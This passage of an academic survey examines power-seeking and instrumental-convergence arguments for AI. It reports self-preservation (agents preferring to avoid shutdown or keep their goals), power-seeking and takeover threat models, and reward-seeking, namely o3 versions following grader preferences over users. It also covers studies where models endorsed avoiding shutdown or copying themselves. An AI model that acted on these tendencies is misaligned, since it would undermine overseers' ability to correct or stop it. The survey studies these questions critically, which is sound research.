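Sia tends to choose actions that leave less to chance, provided that its values for different worlds follow the same bell curve. An action that might lead to any of a huge number of worlds has an expected utility close to the average, because the good and bad possibilities largely cancel out. An action whose result is certain is more likely to be very good or very bad. Suppose Sia can choose between two such actions and one gamble over a huge number of worlds. The gamble is best only when both certain results are worse than average, which happens about a quarter of the time, so each certain action is best about three-eighths of the time.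 Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources leaves less to chance, and notes that Sia may leave more to chance by enhancing its own reasoning, since it can't predict what it will choose afterwards.

Sia also tends to preserve its desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will choose the first prize. Changing them leads to one possible world, while keeping them leads to the better of two others. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

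Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. Even if they are right that the change isn't irrational, a forecaster can still predict a bias against it in some agents. In Gallow's example, Sia keeps its desires because it judges every result by the desires it has now, and any agent that chooses this way will have the same bias.

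Finally, Sia tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. Suppose it can take a prize today or wait, with a different prize available on each of the next four days. The game ends when Sia takes a prize. If the values of all five prizes come from the same distribution, today's prize is the best a fifth of the time, so Sia waits four times out of five. A resolute Sia waits because four of its five plans begin with waiting, while a sophisticated Sia waits because it compares today's prize with the best of the others.

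This bias doesn't always favour survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. All else equal, a resolute Sia will probably play, because far more of its plans begin with playing. A sophisticated Sia is more likely to play it safe. Gallow concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence contains some truth but is mostly false. The biases also only make some choices more likely than others, and even the favoured choices may be unlikely overall.

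A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online draft of the paper, objects to this model with an example. An agent acts a million times in a world made up of 1,000 numbers. Each action can change one number by 0.01, but if the agent uses its first action to improve its technology, each later action can change a number by 0.1. If the agent wants to raise one number as far as possible, it can add almost 100,000 with the better technology and only 10,000 without it. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, almost all the best plans could still start by improving technology.

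Gallow's assumptions don't allow for this advantage. If Sia values each complete history independently, a history that begins with better technology is no more likely to be its favourite than one that begins with any other action. There are about 2,000 possible first actions (a rise or a fall in each of 1,000 numbers), so Sia would improve its technology first in only about one in 2,000 cases. The commenter's conclusion follows only if the values of different histories are connected, for example if Sia cares only about the final numbers and values similar results similarly. Most goals that people would give an AI system are like this. A system that wants a number to be high will usually prefer it higher still, and won't care which action came first. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the model to forecast how systems with such goals will behave.

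The same difference explains why Gallow and Tarsney reach such different results. Gallow records Sia's action as part of every outcome, so no position can offer all the lotteries that another does. Tarsney allows an agent to reach the same outcome from either position. Gallow defends the finer description by arguing that a real agent might, for instance, dislike taking time away from calculating digits of π. That is possible, but treating every such difference as equally likely to matter is a strong assumption about the agent's goals.

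### From useful power to catastrophic pursuit

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about AI often run together:

1. Goal Realization: certain things would make many different goals easier to achieve.
2. Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

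Money would help most people achieve their goals, and most people pursue some. Few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad argues that forecasts of catastrophe need the claim that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem shows that most reward functions favour keeping options open, but an agent could keep its options open in order to benefit people.

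Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would in fact enter it, developers could avoid the danger by building a Dreamland. If they would instead treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour. The second possibility is more plausible, so we can predict little from the count unless we know which states the agent regards as different.

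His other objection is to reassigning rewards. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would behave terribly if we swapped those values, but this doesn't show that the person could easily have had the swapped values. Training likewise makes some goals far more likely than others. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad writes that we want to know what will happen given the choices developers actually make.

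These are good objections to forecasts made by counting or swapping goals, including those based on Propositions 3 and 4. They don't affect Proposition 2, because it applies to every agent that meets its conditions. Proposition 2 supports a version of Goal Pursuit, but only for positions whose lotteries surround the alternatives, and we can't use it to predict how far the agent will go.

Thorstad doubts that developers will build agents with goals bad enough to make them go that far. He reports asking GPT-4o how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible if it were superintelligent. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows the model could recognise a bad plan, but what a model writes about an imaginary situation is weak evidence of how it would act in a real one.

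Even an agent that pursues power may not want to take it from anyone else. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power to get its way usually limits what others can achieve.

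Forecasts of extreme power-seeking are strongest for agents with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected utility maximiser can't be in a better position. Tarsney adds that near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small difference to their expected utility. How much an agent will risk for such power depends on what it can get without that power.

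Suppose an agent could gain enough control over the factory to give any one product a 95 per cent chance and the others 2.5 per cent each. The hard-to-please agent can already use the boost to get its favourite product with a 60 per cent chance. If a failed attempt would leave it with a product it values at 0, it will try to gain control when the chance of success is above about 63 per cent (0.6/0.95). The easily pleased agent can already use the veto to guarantee a product it likes. It won't try to gain control even if success is certain, because it would then face a 2.5 per cent chance of the bad product.

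An agent with little influence may accept much worse odds. If it values only one of 1,000 equally likely outcomes and can't affect which one occurs, it will try to gain 95 per cent control even if its chance of success is only slightly better than one in a thousand. These three forecasts don't require expected utility theory. Each agent regards every outcome as either good or bad, so stochastic dominance is enough to predict that it will choose whichever option makes a good outcome more likely.

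Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be much less useful for predicting what AI agents will do in a world like today's, where no one can hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power there usually carries serious risks and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life. To predict whether an agent will seek power in those conditions, we need to know how much it values what it would give up.

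## Predicting power-seeking without any rationality axiom

The forecast based on Tarsney's Proposition 2 still assumes that the agent respects stochastic dominance and keeps to its plans. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli make neither assumption. Their theorem covers agents that choose at random and agents that always pick the outcome they value least. It replaces the rationality assumptions with a condition on how a decision procedure responds when someone changes its settings.

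### Orbits and retargetability

Their main example comes from Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can end up with either an apple or a cherry if he goes right. Suppose the agent that controls him assigns these three outcomes the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that maximises utility survives under four of the six possible orders, the same count as in the shutdown example for Turner and colleagues' theorem.

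In general, a decision procedure f has a setting θ, such as a utility function or a reward function. We write f(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set A when its setting is θ. We say θ favours B over A if f(B | θ) > f(A | θ). In the example, A contains only death, and B contains the apple and the cherry. The orbit of θ is the set of all settings we can get by permuting its entries, so the orbit of (10, 5, 0) has six members.

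A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. In each orbit, at least as many settings then favour B as favour A. A procedure is multiply retargetable if there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns any setting that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The new setting is one that the procedure allows.
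3. Two different permutations never lead to the same new setting, even from different starting points.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that in every orbit of such a procedure,

(number of settings that favour B) ≥ n × (number of settings that favour A).

The proof works by counting utility settings. In the example, the two settings that favour death are (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), with utilities listed in the order death, apple, cherry. Swapping the utilities of death and the apple gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5). Swapping those of death and the cherry gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). These four settings are all different and all favour survival, so at least twice as many settings favour survival as favour death. The argument holds as long as the swaps reverse the result, whatever the reason the procedure favours an outcome.

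The table gives the chance of survival under four procedures. Each row covers two of the six settings. The noisy chooser follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and the satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

| Utility of death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Noisy chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |

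The minimiser always takes the outcome it values least, yet it avoids the ghost under as many settings as the maximiser does. The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die under only two settings, and the other four are ties. The inequality still holds because no setting makes death more likely, so "most" here means most of the settings that are not ties.

### Which procedures qualify

A program that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time under every setting. No setting makes death more likely than survival, so a permutation has nothing to reverse and the program meets the condition trivially. Another program reads a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers saves Pac-Man, so n is 5. A program that always goes to the ghost doesn't meet the condition, because no setting makes it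 do anything else.

By the same definition, a program that always goes to the apple is retargetable away from death, although nobody can redirect it. If we rewrote the die program to go to the ghost on every number except 1, most of its settings would lead to death. For programs this simple, we check the condition by listing what each setting does, which already answers the forecaster's question. The theorem helps more when we know how a procedure responds to swaps but can't calculate its choices. For example, some procedures depend only on the expected utilities of the options, so they have no built-in bias for or against particular outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for all such procedures, provided that relabelling outcomes yields n copies of the smaller set of options within the larger one.

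A forecaster can't chain these results together. Suppose a procedure chooses X, Y and Z with the probabilities shown.

| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

X beats Y in two of the three settings, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two. So counting settings can produce a cycle, for the same reason that majority voting did on the company board.

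### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. The player starts with five possible moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If an agent takes the move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings favour the other moves as favour climbing down.

Now suppose that every move except climbing down is fatal. If rewards depend on final outcomes rather than moves, most reward functions favour climbing down, because the agent can reach more outcomes alive than dead. Counting reward functions over moves gives the opposite forecast. As with the triviality problem, the forecaster has to know what the agent's goals are about before counting them.

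After 1,000 steps, the player could see far more screens outside the first room than inside it. An agent that maximises the reward of its final screen will therefore leave the room under most reward functions. If 500 times as many screens required leaving as staying, n would be 500.

Learning algorithms also have to be able to find these outcomes. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room under any such reward, so no permutation of the rewards can retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli argue that an algorithm able to explore three more rooms is retargetable. If it learns to stay with the key in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword elsewhere, and swapping their rewards makes it go to the sword instead. This argument assumes that every item's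 reward is positive. If every item carried a penalty, the agent would do best to finish with nothing, and swapping the penalties would give it no reason to leave.

Predicting that trained agents will seek power therefore requires assuming some competence, but no axiom about preferences. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are more retargetable, because people value algorithms that can learn many tasks. They also speculate that training may give capable agents internal goals, and that different rewards would produce different goals. If so, most reward functions would produce advanced agents that seek power. They don't claim to have proved this, and they note that the result isn't a concern if an AI is aligned with human interests.

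### From most settings to one agent

The random program survives more often than not, but it doesn't pursue survival. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to someone who drives to a randomly chosen destination, not someone who turns the steering wheel at random. If survival required five correct turns with two options at each, a program that turned at random would survive about 3 per cent of the time. The random program does better only because we assumed it can reach whatever outcome it picks.

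If we locked the way to the fruit, a maximiser whose goal was the fruit would look for another way in, while the random program might pick again from what was left. The theorem shows which outcomes are more common across settings, but not how hard an agent will work to reach them or what it will sacrifice. People who worry about AI resisting shutdown are mainly worried about that effort.

Counting settings is also different from estimating how likely they are. Suppose developers have a 45 per cent chance of choosing each of the two settings that favour death, and a 2.5 per cent chance of choosing each of the four that favour survival. A maximiser then dies 90 per cent of the time, even though most settings favour survival.

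We can calculate how uneven the probabilities must be to reverse the forecast. Suppose no setting that favours A is more than c times as likely as any of the n settings that the permutations turn it into. Then the odds of a setting that favours B are at least n to c. In Pac-Man, survival remains more likely as long as c is below 2. If n is 1,000, the developers' choices would have to favour A by a factor of at least 1,000 to reverse the forecast.

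Such large factors are plausible when developers choose rewards on purpose. Thorstad makes a similar point about the values that people acquire through upbringing. Developers also tend to reward a few features they can observe, such as points scored or tests passed. Most permutations of a reward function over millions of states would assign values with no pattern, and nobody would write such a function. Permuting the weights on a few features, as in the example of the key and the sword, is more realistic but leaves fewer permutations to count.

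### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, restrict the count to goals that training could have produced. They assume the agent learns a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function that makes the agent's behaviour in training optimal. For example, when agents were trained on the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted their training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

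Suppose a trained agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Its training doesn't determine the rewards of states it never visited, so we can permute these rewards and still have a goal that fits the training. If a goal makes the agent shut down, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent collects a shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the reward for the other state repeatedly.

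If the agent discounts each further step by a factor γ of 0.9, the value of a state that it can enter immediately and stay in counts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times. If shutdown is worth 8 and this state is worth 0.5, staying yields 5, so the agent shuts down. After the two values are swapped, shutdown yields 0.5 and staying yields 80, so the agent keeps running.

Krakovna and Kramar prove that if n states allow such a swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90 per cent with nine such states. A state allows the swap if its discounted visits add up to more than 1. For a state that the agent can't reach until the thirtieth step, they add up to about 0.47 with a discount factor γ of 0.9, but about 75 with γ at 0.99. More states therefore allow the swap when the agent is more patient, which raises the minimum share of goals that lead it to avoid shutdown.

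The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent can't return to any state from its training, and that shutdown is new to it. If developers had included shutdown in training, swapping its reward could produce a goal that no longer fits the training. Krakovna and Kramar turn the count into a probability by assuming that the agent is equally likely to learn any compatible goal. Thorstad points out that this assumption lets us make shutdown as unlikely as we like by adding states to which the agent can return. For instance, describing a room as 99 squares instead of one raises the guaranteed share from 50 to 99 per cent, although the training hasn't changed.

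The CoinRun results are evidence against the assumption. The agents pursued a simple, familiar goal in the new levels, whereas most of the reward functions compatible with their training assign arbitrary values to unfamiliar states. A forecaster would do better to ask which simple goals fit the training and what each implies about shutdown.

### Turner's change of mind

In a doctoral dissertation, Turner (2022) wrote that the theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with ours. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) reported having "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems", and blamed the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward.

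The paper with Tadepalli already included a version of this objection in a footnote. Rewards change a network during training, but they don't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Swapping two rewards may not swap the trained network's behaviour. The proof still holds, but the easiest argument that trained networks meet the theorem's condition does not.

### Attempts to redirect trained models

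Researchers have since redirected trained systems by other means. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to find cheese in a maze. The researchers found 11 internal channels that tracked the cheese, and they could change the network's destination by editing a single activation, one of the numbers the network computes as it runs. They also found that the network pursued several goals depending on the context, so a single reward function would describe it poorly.

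Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, steered language models by adding a short text to the end of each prompt. One version encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. Another model judged whether each answer to 76 scenarios proposed or endorsed behavior such as an AI avoiding shutdown or copying itself. Each cell gives the share of answers that did, first with the encouraging text and then with the restraining one.

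| Version of Qwen3 | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.9%, 23.5% | 60.0%, 25.4% |
| Instruct | 71.8%, 4.2% | 81.7%, 2.8% |
| Thinking | 81.7%, 9.9% | 73.2%, 4.2% |

The models trained further to follow instructions or reason were much easier to redirect than the base models. This fits the speculation that more useful systems are more retargetable. Size had no consistent effect, since the gap between the two percentages grew with size only for the Instruct models. The experiment can't show that most settings favour power, because Hoscilowicz chose one text to push the models in each direction.

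*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behaviour. The researchers train a model on invented documents that describe the differing preferences of two authorities, then measure how far it does what it believes the grader wants. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through reinforcement learning, without safety training, often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. To predict what such a model will do, we need to know what it believes about its grader as well as how its developers rewarded it.

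Power-seeking seems to be rare in ordinary work when nothing pushes models toward or away from it. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports it in 1.82 per cent of system administration tasks given to frontier models, and correcting for false alarms lowered that figure.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same 76 scenarios as Hoscilowicz to test one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at successive points in its training. The share of power-seeking answers was 25.0 per cent after the model learned from example answers and 38.2 per cent after it learned from comparisons between answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions such as mathematics and coding, the share peaked at 46.1 per cent at step 200 and fell to 11.8 per cent by the end.

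More reinforcement learning therefore didn't steadily increase power-seeking in this model. The exact percentages are uncertain because two automated judges agreed on only 69 per cent of answers on average, though they agreed on 88 per cent at the end of training. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem compares different reward settings under the same training process, while Alparslan and colleagues followed a single setting over time.

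None of these experiments retrains a system with its rewards permuted and counts the results. In a game with one fatal outcome and two safe ones, this test would take six sets of training runs, one for each way of assigning the three rewards to the outcomes. If the training process is retargetable in the way Turner and Tadepalli describe, the sets in which survival is more common should outnumber those in which death is more common by at least two to one.

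## How rationality conditions can be tested on finite data

Testing whether a training process is retargetable requires training a system repeatedly. Testing the axioms takes less work, because we can offer choices to an existing system. But we can record only finitely many choices, and some axioms are compatible with every finite record.

Finite data can't show that an agent violates continuity. Gustafsson's candy-bar buyer violates it by refusing any risk of death for a second bar. If we offer the bar with a one-in-a-million risk of death, and then with a one-in-a-billion risk, the buyer refuses both times. But a buyer who satisfies continuity would also refuse both offers if death were more than a billion times as bad as missing a bar. Offering a smaller risk only raises that number. A single acceptance would show that avoiding death doesn't have strict priority. Similarly, a test could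 show that an AI system doesn't give shutdown instructions strict priority, but no test could show that it does.

Whether finite data can refute an axiom depends on the axiom's logical form. Transitivity applies to every three options, so three preferences can refute it. Continuity requires that a suitable probability exist, and we can't refute that by trying some probabilities and failing. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (Dale, 2022) notes that when a theory consists only of universal claims, each of them rules out some possible observation. Completeness is also a universal claim, but we can't observe a violation if the agent must always pick something. The Allais choices refute independence unless the agent was indifferent, and we can exclude indifference by adding a cent to each rejected gamble and offering the choices again.

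Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes we know the agent's preferences over infinitely many lotteries. Other theorems apply to finite records, and in *Revealed Rationality* the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using three of them to test AI models. Each theorem gives a condition that the record meets exactly when some beliefs, some utility function or both would explain it. If a record meets the condition, no further test of the same data can reject that standard of rationality.

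### Stated probabilities

The statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem applies to an agent that states a probability p(E) for each of several events. A bettor can buy or sell, at a price of p(E), a bet that pays $1 if E happens. If the bettor's stake on event Eᵢ is bᵢ (negative for a sale), the profit in state ω is

Π(ω) = Σ bᵢ[1ᵢ(ω) − p(Eᵢ)],

where 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if Eᵢ happens in that state and 0 otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of stakes that makes a profit in every state. De Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists exactly when the stated numbers fit some probability distribution.

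To measure how incoherent the numbers are, we look for the best Dutch book:

L = max over stakes of the lowest Π(ω), subject to Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 30 per cent to theorem A but 40 per cent to A and lemma B both being true. The bettor buys half a bet on A for 15 cents and sells half a bet on the pair for 20 cents. If both are true, the payouts cancel. If only A is true, the bettor collects another 50 cents, and if A is false, nobody pays anything more. The bettor always makes at least 5 cents, and no other stakes guarantee more, so L is 0.05. This is also the smallest correction that would make the agent coherent, since moving each probability by 0.05 makes both 35 per cent.

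An agent can get a perfect score of 0 and still be badly wrong, for example by giving rain a 1 per cent chance every day in a wet city. If the events are mathematical claims, the test also measures how much the agent has been able to compute.

### Purchases and GARP

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem about agents that divide a budget between goods. If an agent buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, it directly reveals that it weakly prefers the first. A chain of such comparisons also reveals a weak preference for the first bundle in the chain over the last. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) says that if an agent has revealed a weak preference for bundle x over bundle y, then x must cost at least as much as y at the prices at which the agent bought y. Otherwise the agent could have bought something at least as good for less money.

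A record satisfies GARP exactly when it can be explained by a utility function under which some small change to any bundle would make the agent better off. Without that requirement, a function that gives every bundle the same utility would explain any record, and the triviality problem would return. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, point out that if any such function explains the purchases, a concave one does too. Concavity is therefore another condition that these records can't refute.

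Suppose that at prices (1, 2) an agent buys (0, 5), meaning none of the first good and five units of the second. At prices (2, 1) it buys (5, 0). It spends 10 each time. At the first prices, (5, 0) would have cost only 5, so the agent has revealed a preference for (0, 5). At the second prices, (0, 5) would have cost only 5, so it has also revealed the opposite preference, which violates GARP.

Afriat's cost-efficiency index measures the size of a violation. We count a chosen bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most a share e of what the agent spent. The index is the value of e at which the violation disappears as we lower e from 1. In this example it is 0.5, because each rejected bundle cost half the budget. A record that satisfies GARP scores 1.

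A score of 1 doesn't guarantee that a record satisfies GARP. Suppose an agent buys (5, 5) at prices (1, 1) and (8, 2) at prices (2, 1). At the first prices, the agent spent 10, and the second bundle would also have cost 10. At the second prices, the agent spent 18, and the first bundle would have cost 15. This violates GARP, but lowering e slightly removes the first comparison, so the index is 1. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such exact ties extremely unlikely. We can also use a money-pump index, which adds up the money a trader could extract around the cycle and divides it by total spending. It gives 3/28, or about 11 per cent, for this record and 50 per cent for the earlier one. However, this index can jump when the agent's choices change only slightly.

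GARP can also help predict what an agent will buy on a new budget. Suppose an agent buys (4, 3) at prices (1, 2), for a total of 10. It will now spend 14 at prices (2, 1), where the old bundle would cost 11. Since it could afford the old bundle, whatever it buys instead will be revealed preferred to that bundle. GARP then requires the new bundle to cost more than 10 at the old prices, so the agent should buy fewer than six units of the first good, although it could afford seven. This single observation rules out only a seventh of the budget line, but further observations can narrow the range.

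### Beliefs and utilities together

An agent might pass both tests and still fail to act on its own probabilities. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's 2015 theorem covers an agent that divides a budget between securities, each of which pays $1 in one state of the world. The theorem gives a condition that the agent's recorded choices meet exactly when they all maximise expected utility under one probability distribution and one increasing, concave utility function for money.

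To check the condition, we pair payoffs from the record so that the first payoff in each pair is larger than the second. Each state and each occasion of choice must appear as often among the first payoffs as among the second payoffs. We then divide the price of the first payoff in each pair by the price of the second. The product of these ratios must be at most 1 for every such set of pairs.

For example, suppose an agent buys (6, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 3) at prices (1, 1). We can pair 6 with 4 and 3 with 2. The price ratios are 2 and 1, and their product is 2, so the record fails. A risk-averse agent values an extra dollar in a state less when it already has more there. Compared with its second purchase, this agent's first purchase gave it more in the first state and less in the second, even though a dollar in the first state cost twice as much relative to a dollar in the second.

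The same record satisfies GARP, because (6, 2) would have cost 8 on the second occasion, when the agent spent only 7. So some utility function explains the purchases, but no risk-averse expected utility maximiser would make them. *Revealed Rationality* adds an index that counts a pair only if the first payoff is still larger after we multiply it by e. This record scores 2/3. A risk-seeking expected utility maximiser can also fail the test, so a failure doesn't by itself show which assumption is wrong.

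*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) reports experiments in which most people's choices fitted some utility function. People also responded to prices in the direction that expected utility theory predicts, but not strongly enough to satisfy the theory. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) found that people's choices were about as consistent with expected utility when probabilities were unknown as when they were known, with large differences between individuals.

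### Choices that vary between trials

Testing an agent that gives different answers to the same question requires a test based on probabilities. Suppose the agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B or B over C, whichever is more frequent.

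A random utility model instead supposes that the agent draws a complete ranking at random before each choice. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Writing P(A, B) for the probability of picking A over B, this implies that

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that conditions of this form are enough for up to five options, while larger sets need additional conditions. They also show that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor random utility implies the other, as the last two rows below illustrate.

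| P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Weak | Strong | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | Yes | No | No |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | No | Yes |

The first row shows a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 and utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The last row shows an agent that draws one of three rankings, ABC, BCA or CAB, with equal probability. Every ranking is transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle, as they did on the company board.

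Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, had 308 people make each of 15 choices among lotteries five times. Weak stochastic transitivity held for 90 per cent of them and strong stochastic transitivity for 50 per cent. Five repeats give only a rough estimate of choice probabilities. If an agent picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, there is about a 32 per cent chance that it will pick B in most of five trials. With 101 trials, that chance falls to about 2 per cent.

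### Indifference, a gap or noise

An agent that picks each of two options half the time may be indifferent, have a preference gap or be choosing noisily. Improving one option by several small amounts can help to tell these cases apart. The table uses the earlier example of the accountant's career A and the musician's career B, with raises that add 1, 3 or 6 to the accountant's money score. The noisy agent gives love and money equal weight and follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Without a raise, all three agents choose A over B half the time.

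| Agent | A + 1 over A | A + 1 over B | A + 3 over B | A + 6 over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap, settled by a coin flip | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Noisy | 62% | 62% | 82% | 95% |

The indifferent agent responds fully to the smallest raise. The agent with a gap responds only when a raise is large enough to close the gap. The noisy agent responds gradually and sometimes chooses A over an improved version of A.

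These frequencies can't distinguish a gap from random switching between two complete rankings. An agent that uses one of the career-chooser's two utility functions each time, with equal probability, would produce the same results as the second row. A sequence of trades might separate the two, because an agent that follows the Caprice Rule won't trade A + 1 for B and then B for A, while the switching agent sometimes will. But a short-sighted agent with a gap may behave just like the switching agent, and then no choice data of this kind will tell them apart. Repeating the choices also won't reveal a gap that the agent always settles in the same way, such as by keeping what it has.

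Treating every reversal as indifference makes a theory too easy to satisfy, because even a cycle among three options could count as indifference among them. Dohmen and Gerasimou counted a lottery as acceptable if a person chose it in any of the five rounds. On that basis, 80 of the 308 people fitted a single ranking across all 75 decisions, 46 of them only because the ranking could include ties. They cite Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak's 1959 warning that researchers using this approach would probably find indifference everywhere.

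Another way to look for gaps in an agent's preferences is to let it decline to choose. In the same experiment, people could postpone any decision, but they paid 50 pence or 50 cents for doing so if that decision was later drawn for payment. They postponed 192 times out of 1,540 on the hardest pair, and 13 times on a pair in which one lottery was plainly better. While other violations became rarer over the five rounds, the share of people who postponed at least once stayed at 15 or 16 per cent, as we'd expect if the gaps were lasting. But the hardest pair also had awkward probabilities, such as 62.5 per cent, and the lowest average payoffs, so some people may have postponed to avoid the effort of choosing.

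### How much a pass is worth

A record can also pass because almost any record would. If prices stay the same, no agent that spends its whole budget can violate GARP. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, warn that a pass may be a success for the theory or a sign that the test is easy to pass.

The usual check, which the economist Stephen Bronars introduced in 1987, is to calculate how often an agent that spends at random would fail. With the earlier prices, (1, 2) and (2, 1), and a budget of 10 each time, the agent violates GARP only if each bundle it picks would have been affordable at the other prices. Each bundle has a one in three chance of this, so the agent fails one time in nine and passes 89 per cent of the time. With ten such pairs of budgets, each for different goods, it passes all ten only about 31 per cent of the time.

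The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure of predictive success that takes this into account:

predictive success = r − a,

where r is the share of agents that pass and a is the share of possible data that would pass. If 95 per cent of agents pass the two-budget test, the theory scores 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If only 80 per cent pass the test with ten pairs, it scores 0.80 − 0.31 = 0.49. The lower pass rate is much better evidence for the theory.

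Even a demanding test can't show that an agent weighs up its options. A program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods passes every GARP test, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities.

Selten's measure doesn't work well for theories that consist of a formula with a few adjustable numbers. Such a formula can match almost no record exactly, so a is close to zero even if the formula can come very near to any record. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, therefore use two other measures. Completeness is

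(baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error),

where the baseline is a simple prediction, such as each lottery's average payoff. The lowest possible error is usually above zero because people's answers vary. If the baseline error is 100, the lowest possible error is 20 and the theory's error is 40, completeness is 60/80, or 75 per cent.

To measure restrictiveness, Fudenberg and colleagues generate many random data sets that meet some basic condition, such as stochastic dominance, and fit the theory to each data set. Restrictiveness is the theory's error divided by the baseline error, averaged over these data sets. A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and one that fits random data no better than the baseline scores 1.

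They applied both measures to prospect theory, which combines weighted probabilities with different attitudes to gains and losses. The theory was nearly complete in predicting how people value lotteries with two outcomes. But Liang (2025) reports in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that its restrictiveness there is only 0.28, so its success may partly reflect flexibility. The theory is more restrictive for lotteries with more outcomes, where a good fit would be stronger evidence for it.

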